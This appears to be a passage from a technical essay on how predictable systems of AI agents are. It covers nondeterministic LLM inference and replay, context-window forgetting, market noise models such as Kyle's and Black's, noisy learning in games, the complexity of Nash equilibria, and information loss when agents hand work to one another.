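In practice, replays often fail even at temperature zero, when there are no random draws to reproduce. Computers store fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. The sum (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, because the first addition loses the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. The differences inside a language model are usually tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two have almost equal scores.

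In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They gave mathematics and programming problems to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using greedy decoding. They ran each problem in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together).

With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one reasoning model on 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or almost three problems, across the configurations. The length of its answers varied by about 9,200 tokens. With the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, neither accuracy nor length varied. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the generated text diverged on over 90 per cent of problems under BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent under FP32.

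In one divergence, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent under one configuration. Under another, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65 to 46.64 per cent, and everything after that word could differ. Higher precision makes such reversals rarer, but FP32 doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the weights in 16 bits and doing the calculations in 32 bits. This used 34 per cent less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4 per cent.

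Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of sums partly to the timing of parallel calculations on a GPU. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, disputes this. Its researchers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits each time. They found that the order depends mainly on batch size. When few requests arrive, the software divides each long sum among more processor cores to keep them busy, and this changes the rounding. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Yuan and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation, since they compared different configurations and did not repeat runs in the same one.

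To see the effect on text, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion weights, at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The company then rewrote the relevant kernels, the low-level routines that run on the GPU, to add numbers in the same order at every batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new kernels took 42 seconds for work that had taken 26.

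Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities in four models run on NVIDIA and Huawei processors, varying the other questions in the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The changes were similar in size across all four models. Numerical variation therefore matters most where several tokens are plausible, as does the random draw.

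This variation doesn't erase the record either. Rounding discards digits only from intermediate results, which the model computes from text that the system still has. When this changes the next token, the software writes that token into the context as usual. The same batch on the same machine also gives the same result again, so the variation is far from fresh, independent noise.

### Operators can replay more than customers can

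Since the Thinking Machines Lab work, developers have been able to choose exact replay in exchange for slower inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, adopted the new kernels and added a seed for each request. The same input and seed then give the same sample, even at temperatures above zero. In sets of 50 trials with varying batches, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced only one. The deterministic mode slowed inference by an average of 34 per cent.

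The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output forced the whole batch through slower kernels and cut the server's throughput by 56 per cent. It proposes generating text at full speed and then checking it, so that only the requests that need determinism are slowed. *Vosti* (2026) adds that consistent kernels are not enough, because the software that schedules requests and reuses earlier results must also supply them with the same inputs. Even so, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) considers exact reproducibility a tractable engineering problem with no fundamental limit.

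Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measured how often a shared seed reproduces the same tokens without special kernels. They wanted to check whether companies that sell access to a model run the model they advertise. A verifier takes the company's output, recomputes the scores at every position, picks tokens using the same seed, and compares them with the company's tokens. More than 98 per cent of the tokens matched.

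Replay is less reliable than that figure suggests. The verifier works from the company's preceding text, so one mismatch doesn't affect the next comparison, but in a free replay the first mismatch changes the context for everything that follows. If 2 per cent of tokens mismatched independently, a replay of 100 tokens would be perfect only 0.98^100 ≈ 13 per cent of the time. Saving the text is therefore much safer than saving only the seed.

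Customers of commercial services often can't set a seed. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that most providers in its tests, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, offered no seed setting. It adds that a seed would not guarantee the same output after a provider changed its infrastructure. Accounts of OpenAI's service differ. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) describes a trial seed setting intended to give "(mostly) consistent output", while *Agents of Discovery* (2025) found no way to set a seed in OpenAI's interface at the time.

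An outside forecaster may therefore be unable to replay a run that the provider could reproduce. This lack of access doesn't make the system itself any simpler. Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed can't keep a web page or a database unchanged, so for a full replay the provider also needs a record of everything the agents received from outside.

### A finite window forgets eventually

The argument so far assumes that the model can still use old text. But a language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. When the window is full, the oldest token drops out to make room for the newest, which is a serious reason to think that sampling does erase information.

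*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats every possible context as one state of a Markov chain, since the probabilities of the next context depend only on the present one. If every token always has some chance of selection, the model can get from any context to any full context window by drawing the right tokens. The chain therefore can't split into separate regions or get stuck in a fixed cycle, so it has exactly one long-run distribution, which doesn't depend on the original prompt.

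The paper demonstrates this with a tiny model that has two possible tokens, 0 and 1, and a context window of three tokens. The model settled into its long-run distribution after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and about 30 steps at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it had not settled after a million steps.

A rough calculation shows how much the argument guarantees for a larger model. Suppose that the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, that each has a probability of at least 10^−9 in every context, and that the window holds 1,000 tokens. Take two copies of the model with completely different contexts. Their probabilities for the next token must overlap by at least 10^−9 for each of the 50,000 tokens, or 5 × 10^−5 in total. We can therefore pair up their draws so that both copies select the same token with at least that probability, without changing how either copy behaves on its own. After 1,000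 matching tokens in a row, the two windows are identical and nothing remains of the original difference. The chance of this is at least

(5 × 10^−5)^1,000 ≈ 10^−4,301

for each window of text. Halving the influence of the starting context could then take about 7 × 10^4,300 windows. At a billion windows a second, this is more than 10^4,284 years. The bound that Zekri and colleagues prove is weaker still, because it uses the least likely single window, with a probability of 10^−9,000 here, and doesn't add up the overlap over all windows. Longer windows make the guarantee much worse. With 100,000 tokens, the guaranteed overlap falls to about 10^−430,103.

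These numbers set only an upper limit on how long forgetting can take, and real models may forget far faster. Two contexts on similar subjects often lead to similar predictions, and the predictions become more alike as the recent text begins to match. If the overlap averaged 0.999 per token, the chance of a fully matching window would be about 37 per cent, and the starting context would soon stop mattering. At an average of 0.99, the chance would be only about 4 in 100,000. An agent can also preserve information by copying it. If it restates its goal before the old statement drops out of the window, the goal can last through many windows, provided the copies stay accurate. Theory alone therefore can't give a realistic rate of forgetting, which depends on how much information survives as agents rewrite text and pass it on.

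The long-run distribution may be hard to calculate even if forgetting is fast. A window of 1,000 tokens can hold up to 15,610 bits, and each new token pushes out only one old token. At least 15,594 of those bits can survive a step, by the definition of memory used in the noise theorems. There are about 10^4,699 possible full windows, so no computer could list them or the probabilities of moving between them.

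### Truncated sampling and stored files

The proof also requires every token to have a chance of selection, which common sampling settings prevent. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both give all other tokens a probability of zero. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) studies simpler text models whose context is the last few tokens. It derives a unique long-run distribution, assuming that every context can eventually lead to every other and that the system doesn't move in a fixed cycle. Top-k and top-p sampling can break these conditions.

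A trading agent's context window might be filled with the repeated sentence "Hold the shares". If the model gives each next token of that sentence a probability above 95 per cent, top-p sampling with p = 0.95 removes every alternative, and the agent repeats the sentence for ever. The same could happen with "Sell the shares". The system would then have at least two long-run distributions, and the starting text would determine which one it reached, however long sampling continued.

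The limited precision of random numbers can have a similar effect. Some generators return only multiples of 2^−24 (about 6 × 10^−8). If a program uses these numbers to pick a position between 0 and 1, most intervals as narrow as 10^−9 lie between two possible values. The tokens in those intervals can never be chosen, even though the model gives them a positive probability.

Files are a bigger problem for the argument because they lie outside the window. Agents can reread their notes, programs and databases long after the original conversation has left the window. Suppose a file records whether a client wants bonds or shares, and no agent ever changes it. Two systems that differ only in this file may behave differently forever, and error-correcting storage preserves the difference. The file is part of the system's state, so a proof about the window alone doesn't apply.

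Sampling can still erase information indirectly, since an unlucky series of tokens might make an agent overwrite its notes or delete a database. If storage has a fixed size and every action remains possible, the whole system could again have a unique long-run distribution. But permissions and backups exist to prevent such accidents, and an agent that can rent more storage no longer has a fixed set of states. Agents can also start ordinary programs, which compute without sampling. A language model that reads and writes a growing file resembles the head of a Turing machine moving along its tape, and random variation in the wording of its messages need not disrupt the computation.

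### Randomness that everyone can see

Recorded randomness may leave a forecasting problem exactly as hard as before. Any deterministic machine could be modified to toss a coin at every step and write the result in a log that it never reads. Its full state would then be random, but its answers would be the same as before and just as hard to predict.

This example is artificial because the coins don't affect the machine. In *Games against Nature* (1985), the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou studied problems in which they do. In one kind of game, two players take turns making yes-or-no moves for a fixed number of rounds, and a rule quickly determines the winner. Deciding whether the first player can force a win in such a game is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. Papadimitriou replaced the second player with coin tosses, which the first player sees before her next move. Deciding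 whether she can win with probability above one half is still among the hardest problems in PSPACE.

A computer can find the player's best chance by working backwards from the end of the game. It averages the two possible continuations at each coin toss and takes the better one at each of her moves. It needs to keep only one line of play in memory at a time. But with 50 moves and 50 tosses there are 2^100 lines of play, and no known method avoids this kind of growth in every case.

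The coins don't make the game easier, because their tosses can produce any replies an opponent could make. If the player has a strategy that beats every opponent, it also beats the coins with certainty. If she has no such strategy, every strategy she could choose loses to some series of replies. With n tosses, the coins produce that series with probability at least 2^−n, so her chance of winning is at most 1 − 2^−n. Finding out whether her chance is exactly 1 therefore solves the original game.

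Suppose an extra coin toss comes before the game. If it lands heads, she plays the game. If it lands tails, she wins only if n + 1 further tosses all land heads. Her overall chance of winning is then above one half if she is certain to win the game, and below one half otherwise.

A forecaster would rarely care about a gap as small as 2^−n. But Adi Shamir's 1990 theorem on interactive proofs implies that the worst cases stay this hard even if we know in advance that her best chance is either above two thirds or below one third.

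Both results are about optimal play, but real agents run particular programs that may play badly. Estimating how often a given program wins is much easier than finding how well the best possible program would do.

### Running the system many times

If the agents' programs are fixed and the period is definite, a forecaster can estimate how likely an event is by Monte Carlo simulation, with a different seed for each run. Suppose that the event has probability p. After N independent runs, the standard error of the estimate is

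√(p(1 − p)/N).

The standard error is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.5/√N. A standard error of 0.01 takes at most 2,500 runs, and halving it takes at most 10,000. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many agents or possible states the system has, so simulation avoids the table of 10^4,699 windows.

The computing needed for each run does depend on the system, because it equals what the system itself uses. Forecasting one month of 100 agents would take as much computing as running them for 2,500 months. Even if all the copies run in parallel, the forecaster still needs faster hardware or a shortcut to finish before the real agents do. One shortcut is a model of the agents that needs less computing, but it may leave out the behaviour that matters.

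Numerical variation matters much less for average accuracy than for an exact replay. Yuan and colleagues also tested their models with random sampling and compared average accuracy across six configurations. When they averaged 64 runs on the 30 competition problems, the standard deviation between configurations was below 0.9 percentage points for every model and number format. With 1,920 answers in each average, the random draws alone could produce a spread of up to 1.1 points, so the numerical differences that changed single answers so much had no clear effect on the average. *Agents of Discovery* repeated an analysis task with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over five days and also found fairly stable average performance, although the researchers could not set a seed.

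*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that deterministic output should not be the standard, because a single fixed answer hides the range of answers a model can give, including rare and dangerous ones. It recommends that services keep the distribution of outputs stable instead of reproducing each output bit for bit. This is a good reason for forecasters to use many seeds, but replay is still useful for investigating a rare outcome once a run has produced it.

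Estimating the probability of a rare outcome also takes many simulation runs. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 occurs on average 2.5 times in 2,500 runs, and in about 8 per cent of such experiments it doesn't occur at all. Estimating its probability to within a tenth of its value would take about 100,000 runs.

Long-run behaviour is harder still to predict. If a market of agents switches between calm and crisis about once in ten years, almost all month-long simulations that start in calm will end in calm, however many are run. To estimate the share of time spent in crisis, the forecaster needs runs much longer than ten years, or a reliable way to choose starting states in the right proportions. For systems of language models, the time by which the system is guaranteed to settle into its long-run distribution is far too long to help. If the system uses files or truncated sampling,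 different starting states may also lead to different long-run distributions.

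## Noise from markets and people enters from outside

Much of what an AI agent can't foresee comes from outside the machines that run it, unlike hardware errors and random sampling. For example, a customer changes an order, a share price falls, or a government publishes new figures. No seed reproduces these events, so they may seem closer to the fresh, independent noise that the theorems assume than a pseudo-random generator's output is. Whether they erase information depends on how the agents respond to them and on how much information the outside world retains.

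### Closed and open systems

In a closed system, the next state depends only on the present state and on fresh noise. Braverman and colleagues state their memory thesis for systems of this kind. An open system also receives input:

X_{t+1} = F(X_t, U_t).

Here X_t is the state of the agents at step t, F is the rule that updates it, and U_t is everything that arrives from outside, such as prices, requests and data.

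A forecaster can treat the system as closed if U_t is a fresh coin toss at every step, because U_t is then just another source of noise. But the outside world usually retains information from earlier steps. Suppose an agent emails a number to a customer, deletes its own copy, and gets the number back a month later in the customer's reply. Because the customer kept the number, the agent and customer together never lost it.

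An agent that can write to web pages, inboxes and shared databases and read them later is like the head of a Turing machine, which keeps nearly all its memory on the tape. A forecaster applying the memory thesis to such an agent has to count all those places as part of the system, which makes the memory M much larger.

Unpredictable input makes the agents' exact path unpredictable whenever they react to it. It damages their stored state only if they write it over something they had stored. Take two agents that follow the price of a share. The first adds every price to a file. After a thousand prices it may be doing something that nobody foresaw, but the file still contains the first price and everything that came before it. The second agent keeps only a running average m, which it updates with each new price p:

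m ← 0.9m + 0.1p.

Each update reduces the influence of the starting value by a tenth, so after 44 prices less than 1 per cent of it remains. The updating rule causes this loss, so it happens even if the price never changes. Random prices make the loss harder to undo. With exact arithmetic and a list of the prices, someone could work backwards to the starting value. Without the list this soon becomes impossible, because the starting value's remaining influence is much smaller than the effect of the unknown prices. Outside noise therefore erases an agent's past only if the agent overwrites its own records and no other record of the input is available, and stock exchanges, for example, keep their price records for years.

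### A market can hide information without losing it

Financial markets mix outside noise with information that some traders hold. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models trade in a single share among three kinds of participant. Noise traders buy or sell a random quantity, u, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ_u. An insider knows the share's eventual value, v, and places an order, x, without seeing u. Market makers, the dealers who take the other side of every order, see only the total order and set a price. Before trading begins, they expect v to be p₀, with a variance of Σ₀.

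In equilibrium, the insider's order and the price are

x = β(v − p₀), with β = σ_u / √Σ₀,

p = p₀ + λ(x + u), with λ = √Σ₀ / (2σ_u).

Each extra share ordered raises the price by λ. The noise orders average zero, so an insider who orders x shares expects to pay p₀ + λx per share and make a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x, which is largest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). A bigger order would push the price too far towards v, and a smaller one would miss profitable trades. The market makers know her strategy and set the price equal to the share's expected value given the total order. Her order can maximize her expected profit while the price equals that expected value only if her orders vary exactly as much as the noise traders' orders do.

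Suppose that the market makers expect a share to be worth $100, with a standard deviation of $10, and the insider knows it is worth $112. The table compares two markets, the second with twice as much noise trading:

| | σ_u = 1,000 shares | σ_u = 2,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Price rise per share ordered (λ) | $0.005 | $0.0025 |
| Insider's order | buys 1,200 | buys 2,400 |
| Noise traders' order | sell 400 | sell 800 |
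| Total order | 800 | 1,600 |
| Price | $104 | $104 |
| Insider's profit | $9,600 | $19,200 |
| Variance of the value once the price is known | 50 | 50 |

Doubling the noise halves the price response and doubles the insider's order, so the price stays the same. In both markets, observing the price removes half of the original variance of 100, which is half a bit of information about v in Shannon's measure. This figure stays constant however much noise there is because the insider adjusts her orders. If she had kept to her old order sizes when the noise doubled, the price would have removed only a fifth of the variance.

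The noise hides the other half from anyone who sees only the price, but not from the insider. She can even work out the noise itself. From the price of $104 she can infer that the total order was 800, and since she bought 1,200, the noise traders must have sold 400. If the insider is an AI agent, a forecaster who sees only prices knows no more than the market makers do, while one who can read the agent's files knows v exactly.

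Noise cannot hide the information for long if trading continues. Kyle also studies a trading day with many rounds, in which the insider spreads out her orders and the price absorbs her information gradually. As the rounds become more frequent, the model approaches one in which the price follows a continuous random walk and looks like pure noise to an outsider throughout the day, yet reflects everything she knew by the close.

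These exact results assume a single insider who cares about her average profit and not about risk. They also assume that market makers compete until they make no profit on average, and that the share's value and the noise orders are independent and follow bell curves. Kyle notes that extra noise would affect prices if the insider disliked risk. *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments* (Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov, 2014) allows almost any pattern of correlation among values, signals and noise orders, and proves that a unique equilibrium with linear rules still exists. The price then need not reveal exactly half of the insider's information. It reveals more, for example, if the noise traders tend to buy when the share is worth more.

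### Noise traders also move prices away from value

Kyle's model represents noise traders as little more than a random number. *Noise* (Black, 1986) describes noise traders as people who trade on noise as if it were information, or who just like to trade. An AI agent that buys because it has found a meaningless pattern in past prices would fit the first description.

Black argues that markets in individual shares could hardly exist without noise traders. Someone with good information about a company would realise that only another well-informed person would take the other side of the trade. One of the two must be making a mistake, and if that person declines, there is no trade. Noise traders trade anyway. As a group they usually lose money, which makes it worthwhile for others to gather information.

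He disagrees with Kyle's model and argues that more noise trading makes prices less accurate. He thinks informed traders also trade more, but not enough to cancel the added noise, because larger positions are riskier and they can never be sure that prices don't already reflect what they know. A forecaster who tries to infer the agents' information from prices would then learn less as noise trading grows.

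The noise in a price also fades. In Black's account, noise traders gradually move a share's price away from its value, but the further it moves, the harder informed traders push it back. If noise and information cause equally large price movements, the variance of daily price changes is about twice that of daily changes in value. When changes are measured over several years, the ratio is well below two, because the market gradually corrects the noise. This is a form of restoration, but a much looser one than in a digital circuit. Black would call a market efficient if the price is between half and twice the value, and he guesses that at least 90 per cent of markets meet this standard at least 90 per cent of the time. He offers no test of the guess, and value cannot be observed.

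### Large crowds are easier to predict than their members

Much outside input comes from many people at once. If their errors are independent, the error in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n people, as it does with repeated simulation runs. Suppose each of 100 customers buys a product on a given day with probability one half. Sales average 50, with a standard deviation of 5, or 10 per cent of the average. With 10,000 customers, sales average 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, or 1 per cent. A forecaster who can't predict any single customer can still predict the day's sales well, unless the customers copy one another or react to the same news.

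Crowds can also come close to meeting the conditions of the noise theorems. Suppose a million agents repeatedly choose among a few strategies, each at random, with probabilities that depend only on the share of agents now using each strategy. These shares are the whole state of the system. Random choice gives each share a standard deviation of up to 0.0005. Each share can therefore carry roughly ten bits from one step to the next, by the estimate for a noisy point on an interval, and a hundred times as many agents would add only about three bits more. The noise is fresh and independent, it affects the state directly, and nothing records it. A million agents without memories may therefore be much easier to forecast than a single agent with a gigabyte of files.

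As the crowd grows, however, averaging also removes the noise that blurs the shares. In an infinitely large population the shares follow an exact equation. The standard one is the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population average:

dx_i/dt = x_i [(Ax)_i − x·Ax].

Here x_i is the share of the population that uses strategy i, and A is a table of payoffs. Strategy i earns (Ax)_i on average against the current population, and x·Ax is the population's average payoff. If a tenth of the population uses a strategy that earns 0.5 more than average, its share grows at a rate of 5 percentage points per unit of time.

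Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, prove that for some payoff table this equation can simulate a universal Turing machine. They start from a system of equations on a 17-dimensional sphere that others had already shown to be universal, and turn it into a game. So no algorithm can always tell whether such a population will ever reach a given region, or even come close to an equilibrium. For the version that moves in separate steps, as real software does, they prove only that it can simulate machines with limited memory.

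The shares in their game stay within a bounded space, so storing an endless tape requires ever finer differences between them. Random choices in a finite population blur those differences, so undecidability applies only to an infinite population. The main difficulty in forecasting a finite one is whatever the individual agents remember.

### Noise in learning can decide where play ends up

Noise can also enter while agents learn from experience, because the payoffs they observe fluctuate. In game theory, a pure strategy is a single choice, and a mixed strategy assigns fixed probabilities to several choices. A pure profile lists one pure strategy for each player.

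*Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) studies a noisy version of the replicator dynamics. At each step, the players shift their probabilities slightly towards the best reply to the others, and a small amount of Gaussian noise perturbs the result. A strategy whose probability falls to zero never returns. If play starts at a pure profile, then as the noise approaches zero the process becomes a Markov chain that jumps between pure profiles. Only one player switches strategy in each jump, and the probability of a switch is proportional to that player's gain from it.

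Suppose two agents each choose a data format. Each earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. The first agent now uses A and the second uses B. The first could switch to B and gain 1, or the second could switch to A and gain 2. If the chance of each switch is proportional to its gain, they settle on A with probability 2/3 and on B with probability 1/3. Neither then has a reason to switch again.

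In larger games, play eventually enters a group of profiles that it can't leave, called a sink equilibrium. This may be a single profile, as in the example, or a cycle. Hakim and colleagues give an algorithm that computes the probability of ending in each sink from any pure starting profile. Its running time grows at most as the 4/3 power of the number of possible moves between profiles. The difficult part is handling moves that don't change the player's payoff, which are extremely rare but may be the only way out of a group of profiles. For mixed starting profiles, they estimate the distribution by simulation. On a laptop, the estimates for fairly large random games settled to within about 1 per cent.

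This helps the forecaster, but "fairly large" refers to the full table of payoffs. With 100 agents and two choices each, the table has 2^100 profiles, or about 10^30. The description can be shorter if each agent's payoff depends on only a few neighbours (a graphical game), but Hakim and colleagues point out that finding the sink equilibria from such a description is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. The noise also does not erase all information about the past. Once the two agents have settled on a format, they keep it forever, so the outcome still depends on an early accident.

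Sinks also don't exactly match the attractors of the noise-free replicator dynamics. An attractor is a smallest set that draws in all nearby play, and earlier work had shown that each one contains at least one sink equilibrium. Many researchers hoped for an exact match, but Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) showed that there isn't one in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*. Their counterexamples include a two-player game with two sinks but only one attractor. They add that outside special cases, such as games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, nobody knows how to compute where this kind of learning ends up.

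Noise that doesn't vanish has a different effect. In *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) study players who keep a running score for each strategy and turn the scores into probabilities, much as softmax does, while random shocks constantly disturb the scores. They prove that in any game and at any noise level, every player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy within a finite time.

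Suppose, for example, that two strategies earn the same on average, but each round adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the difference between their scores. These errors accumulate, so after 2,500 rounds the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2,500 = 5. With a difference of 5, softmax gives the leading strategy a probability of 99.3 per cent, so the player almost always chooses it, although it is no better than the other.

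The player may later drift towards another strategy. Cauvin and colleagues prove that play can settle only at a pure Nash equilibrium, where each player uses a single strategy and no player gains by changing strategy alone. Rock-paper-scissors has no pure equilibrium, so players with noisy scores keep switching at random between nearly pure strategies and never settle at the balanced mixture of one third each. Noise therefore narrows the possible endpoints but makes the mixed equilibrium a poor forecast of their play.

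*Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) shows that the effect of noise depends on the type of game. In games where one side tries to minimise what the other tries to maximise, noise drives play towards the extremes. In some other games, including competition between firms that choose how much to produce, play stays concentrated in a region around the equilibrium, and the paper estimates the region's size. In those games, a forecaster could give a useful range without knowing the exact path.

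All these results concern agents that keep a score or probability for each of a few strategies. A bidding program that adjusts its offers by trial and error may work this way. A language-model agent that rereads its notes and old messages has a far larger state, and the theorems do not cover it.

### Random payoffs do not make equilibria easy to find

Economists often forecast behaviour by computing a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if players can use mixed strategies, so the open question was how long it takes to find one.

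The complexity class PPAD, which Papadimitriou introduced in 1991, captures this difficulty. It is defined by a task involving a huge number of numbered boxes. A short program takes a box's number and gives the numbers of the next and previous boxes, if they exist, so the boxes form chains and loops. Box 0 has a next box but no previous one, so it starts a chain. That chain can't branch or return to an earlier box, and there are finitely many boxes, so it must end. The task is to find a chain end other than box 0. With 100-bit numbers, walking along the chain could take up to 2^100 steps. PPAD consists of the problems that an efficient procedure can translate into this task. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for the hardest of them or proved that none exists.

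Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in PPAD, even with only two players. They then asked whether noise makes the problem easier, using smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses a problem and random noise changes it slightly. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng had used this approach to explain why the simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems, works well in practice. The method takes exponential time on some carefully constructed problems, but a little noise removes the structure that makes them hard.

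Chen and colleagues showed that adding small noise to a game's payoffs doesn't make an equilibrium easy to find, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast randomised algorithm. If noise changes each payoff by at most σ, an equilibrium of the noisy game leaves each player within 2σ of the best payoff they could get in the original game by changing only their own strategy. A fast method for noisy games would therefore also find approximate equilibria of the original game. Chen and colleagues proved that finding these is among the hardest problems in PPAD when the permitted error shrinks like a power of 1/n, where n is the number of strategies, so noise that shrinks at the same rate doesn't help. Games with entirely random payoffs are often easier. If all payoffs are independent random numbers, a large two-player game has a pure equilibrium about 63 per cent of the time, and a computer can find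 one by checking every pair of choices.

This argument fails for noise of constant size, such as noise that stays at 0.01 however large the game is. An algorithm from 2003 finds equilibria to within a constant error in about n^(log n) steps, which is slow but much faster than exponential time. Chen and colleagues conjectured that constant noise would make equilibria easy to compute.

Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria*, proved the opposite. Their construction protects a hard game from noise by repetition:

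1. They take a small hard game and replace each payoff with a large block of identical copies, so that each original strategy becomes many equivalent ones.
2. Independent noise then changes every copy. If a player spreads her choices evenly over 10,000 copies, noise of size 0.1 per entry shrinks to about 0.1/√10,000 = 0.001, while the original payoff keeps its full size.
3. Players might instead concentrate on a few copies where the noise happens to be favourable. To prevent this, the researchers add a large random game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A pair of choices that is unusually good for one player is then usually bad for the other, who moves away. With high probability, every equilibrium spreads over many strategies.

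An equilibrium of the noisy game therefore gives an approximate equilibrium of the hard game hidden inside it. Repeating the hidden game protects it from the noise through the same averaging that makes crowds predictable. The proof works even if the noise is larger than the hidden game's payoffs by a factor that grows like a power of n. The problem also stays hard for algorithms that succeed on only a small fraction of the noisy versions, so hard cases are not rare.

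The theorem describes how difficulty grows with the size of the game. Its proof hides a game with b strategies in a noisy game with b^100 strategies, so hiding even a two-strategy game takes about 10^30. A smaller construction may exist, but this one gives no reason to expect the same difficulty in a market with a few dozen strategies. The noise also differs from that in the dynamical theorems because it changes the payoffs once, before the solver starts, and then stays fixed.

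### Agents may never reach an equilibrium

A computation that is hard for a forecaster is usually hard for the agents too. If no efficient algorithm can find a large game's equilibrium, agents with limited computing power have no general way to reach it either. The forecaster then needs to know what the agents do instead, and their behavior may be quite simple. Hakim and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that in some games no learning rule leads to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point.

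The opposite can also happen, as Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 with a game whose equilibrium is easy to compute but misleading. In one version, two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. The first wants to match the second, and the second wants to choose the number that follows the first player's, with 1 following 3. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time. But if each player always chooses the best reply to the other's past choices, a learning rule called fictitious play, they cycle through six pairs of choices. Starting from 1 and 1, the second player moves to 2, the first follows to 2, the second moves to 3, and so on.

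*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives a polynomial-time test of whether a proposed cycle is stable, meaning that play still follows it after a small change in the starting conditions. The test gives the same answer for fictitious play and the replicator dynamics, and it doesn't require computing an equilibrium. A cycle that is also a sink equilibrium always passes. Finding a stable cycle may still be hard, because the test only checks proposed cycles.

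A predictable cycle doesn't guarantee a long-run distribution either. The paper cites a result about continuous fictitious play in two-player games. If play follows a cycle of more than four profiles and the game has an equilibrium that uses every strategy, the players' average behaviour never settles. As their histories lengthen, new choices change the averages more slowly, so each round of the cycle takes longer than the last. In Shapley's game a forecaster can therefore predict the next profile, but the share of time spent in each keeps changing.

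## Agents lose information and also correct errors

Agents in a group communicate mostly in text. One agent might search the web and report what it found, another might summarize several reports, and a third might act on the summary. Information can be lost at every hand-over, even if the hardware works perfectly. Of the disturbances discussed so far, these losses may most closely resemble the erasure that the noise theorems require, because they affect the text that agents use to decide what to do next. But agents can also check one another's work and correct mistakes before they add up.

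### Most of what an agent reads goes no further

The best measurements come from logs of a research agent, a program that answers a question by searching the web many times and opening some of the pages it finds. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026), a single-author preprint, analysed 600 runs of this kind. It counted a search result as carried forward if the agent's next turn named the result's web address or the distinctive words of its title. In the 550 searches that returned a single result, the agent carried that result forward 57 per cent of the time. When a search returned between 5 and about 40 results, the agent carried forward roughly a third of them, however long the list was.

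Crowding had a larger effect over the rest of the run. For each of 98,768 web addresses, He recorded how many addresses the agent had already collected when it arrived and whether the agent ever opened it. The analysis compared only addresses that arrived with a similar number of page openings still to come, so long searches on hard questions did not distort the result. With 6 to 12 openings left, the agent eventually opened 11.5 per cent of the addresses that arrived when it had collected 5 to 15, but only 3.0 per cent of those that arrived when it had collected more than 250. Overall, an address's chance of being opened was proportional to b^−0.34, where b is the number of addresses collected. Collecting ten times as many addresses cut each one's chance by just over half.

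The preprint uses these figures to estimate how much a team of agents delivers. Suppose that a task has N findings and that the team has k levels. At each level, an agent receives b items, writes one summary and passes it up. It keeps each item with probability C b^−δ, where C is 0.571 and δ is 0.34. A finding has to survive all k levels, and b^k equals N, so the expected number that reach the final answer is

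Y = N × (C b^−δ)^k = C^k N^(1−δ).

With 100 findings, a single agent that reads everything keeps each one with probability 0.571 × 100^−0.34 ≈ 0.12, so about 12 reach the answer. In a team with two levels, ten agents condense ten findings each, and an eleventh condenses their ten reports. A finding survives each level with probability 0.26 and both levels with probability 0.068, so only about 7 reach the answer. Splitting the work doesn't reduce the loss from crowding, because two rounds with ten items per agent lose as much as one round with 100, and the extra summary multiplies the chance of survival by another 0.571. Misunderstandings add to the loss. From 1,012 logs of other multi-agent systems, He estimates that an agent misunderstands about one in sixteen instructions from another agent.

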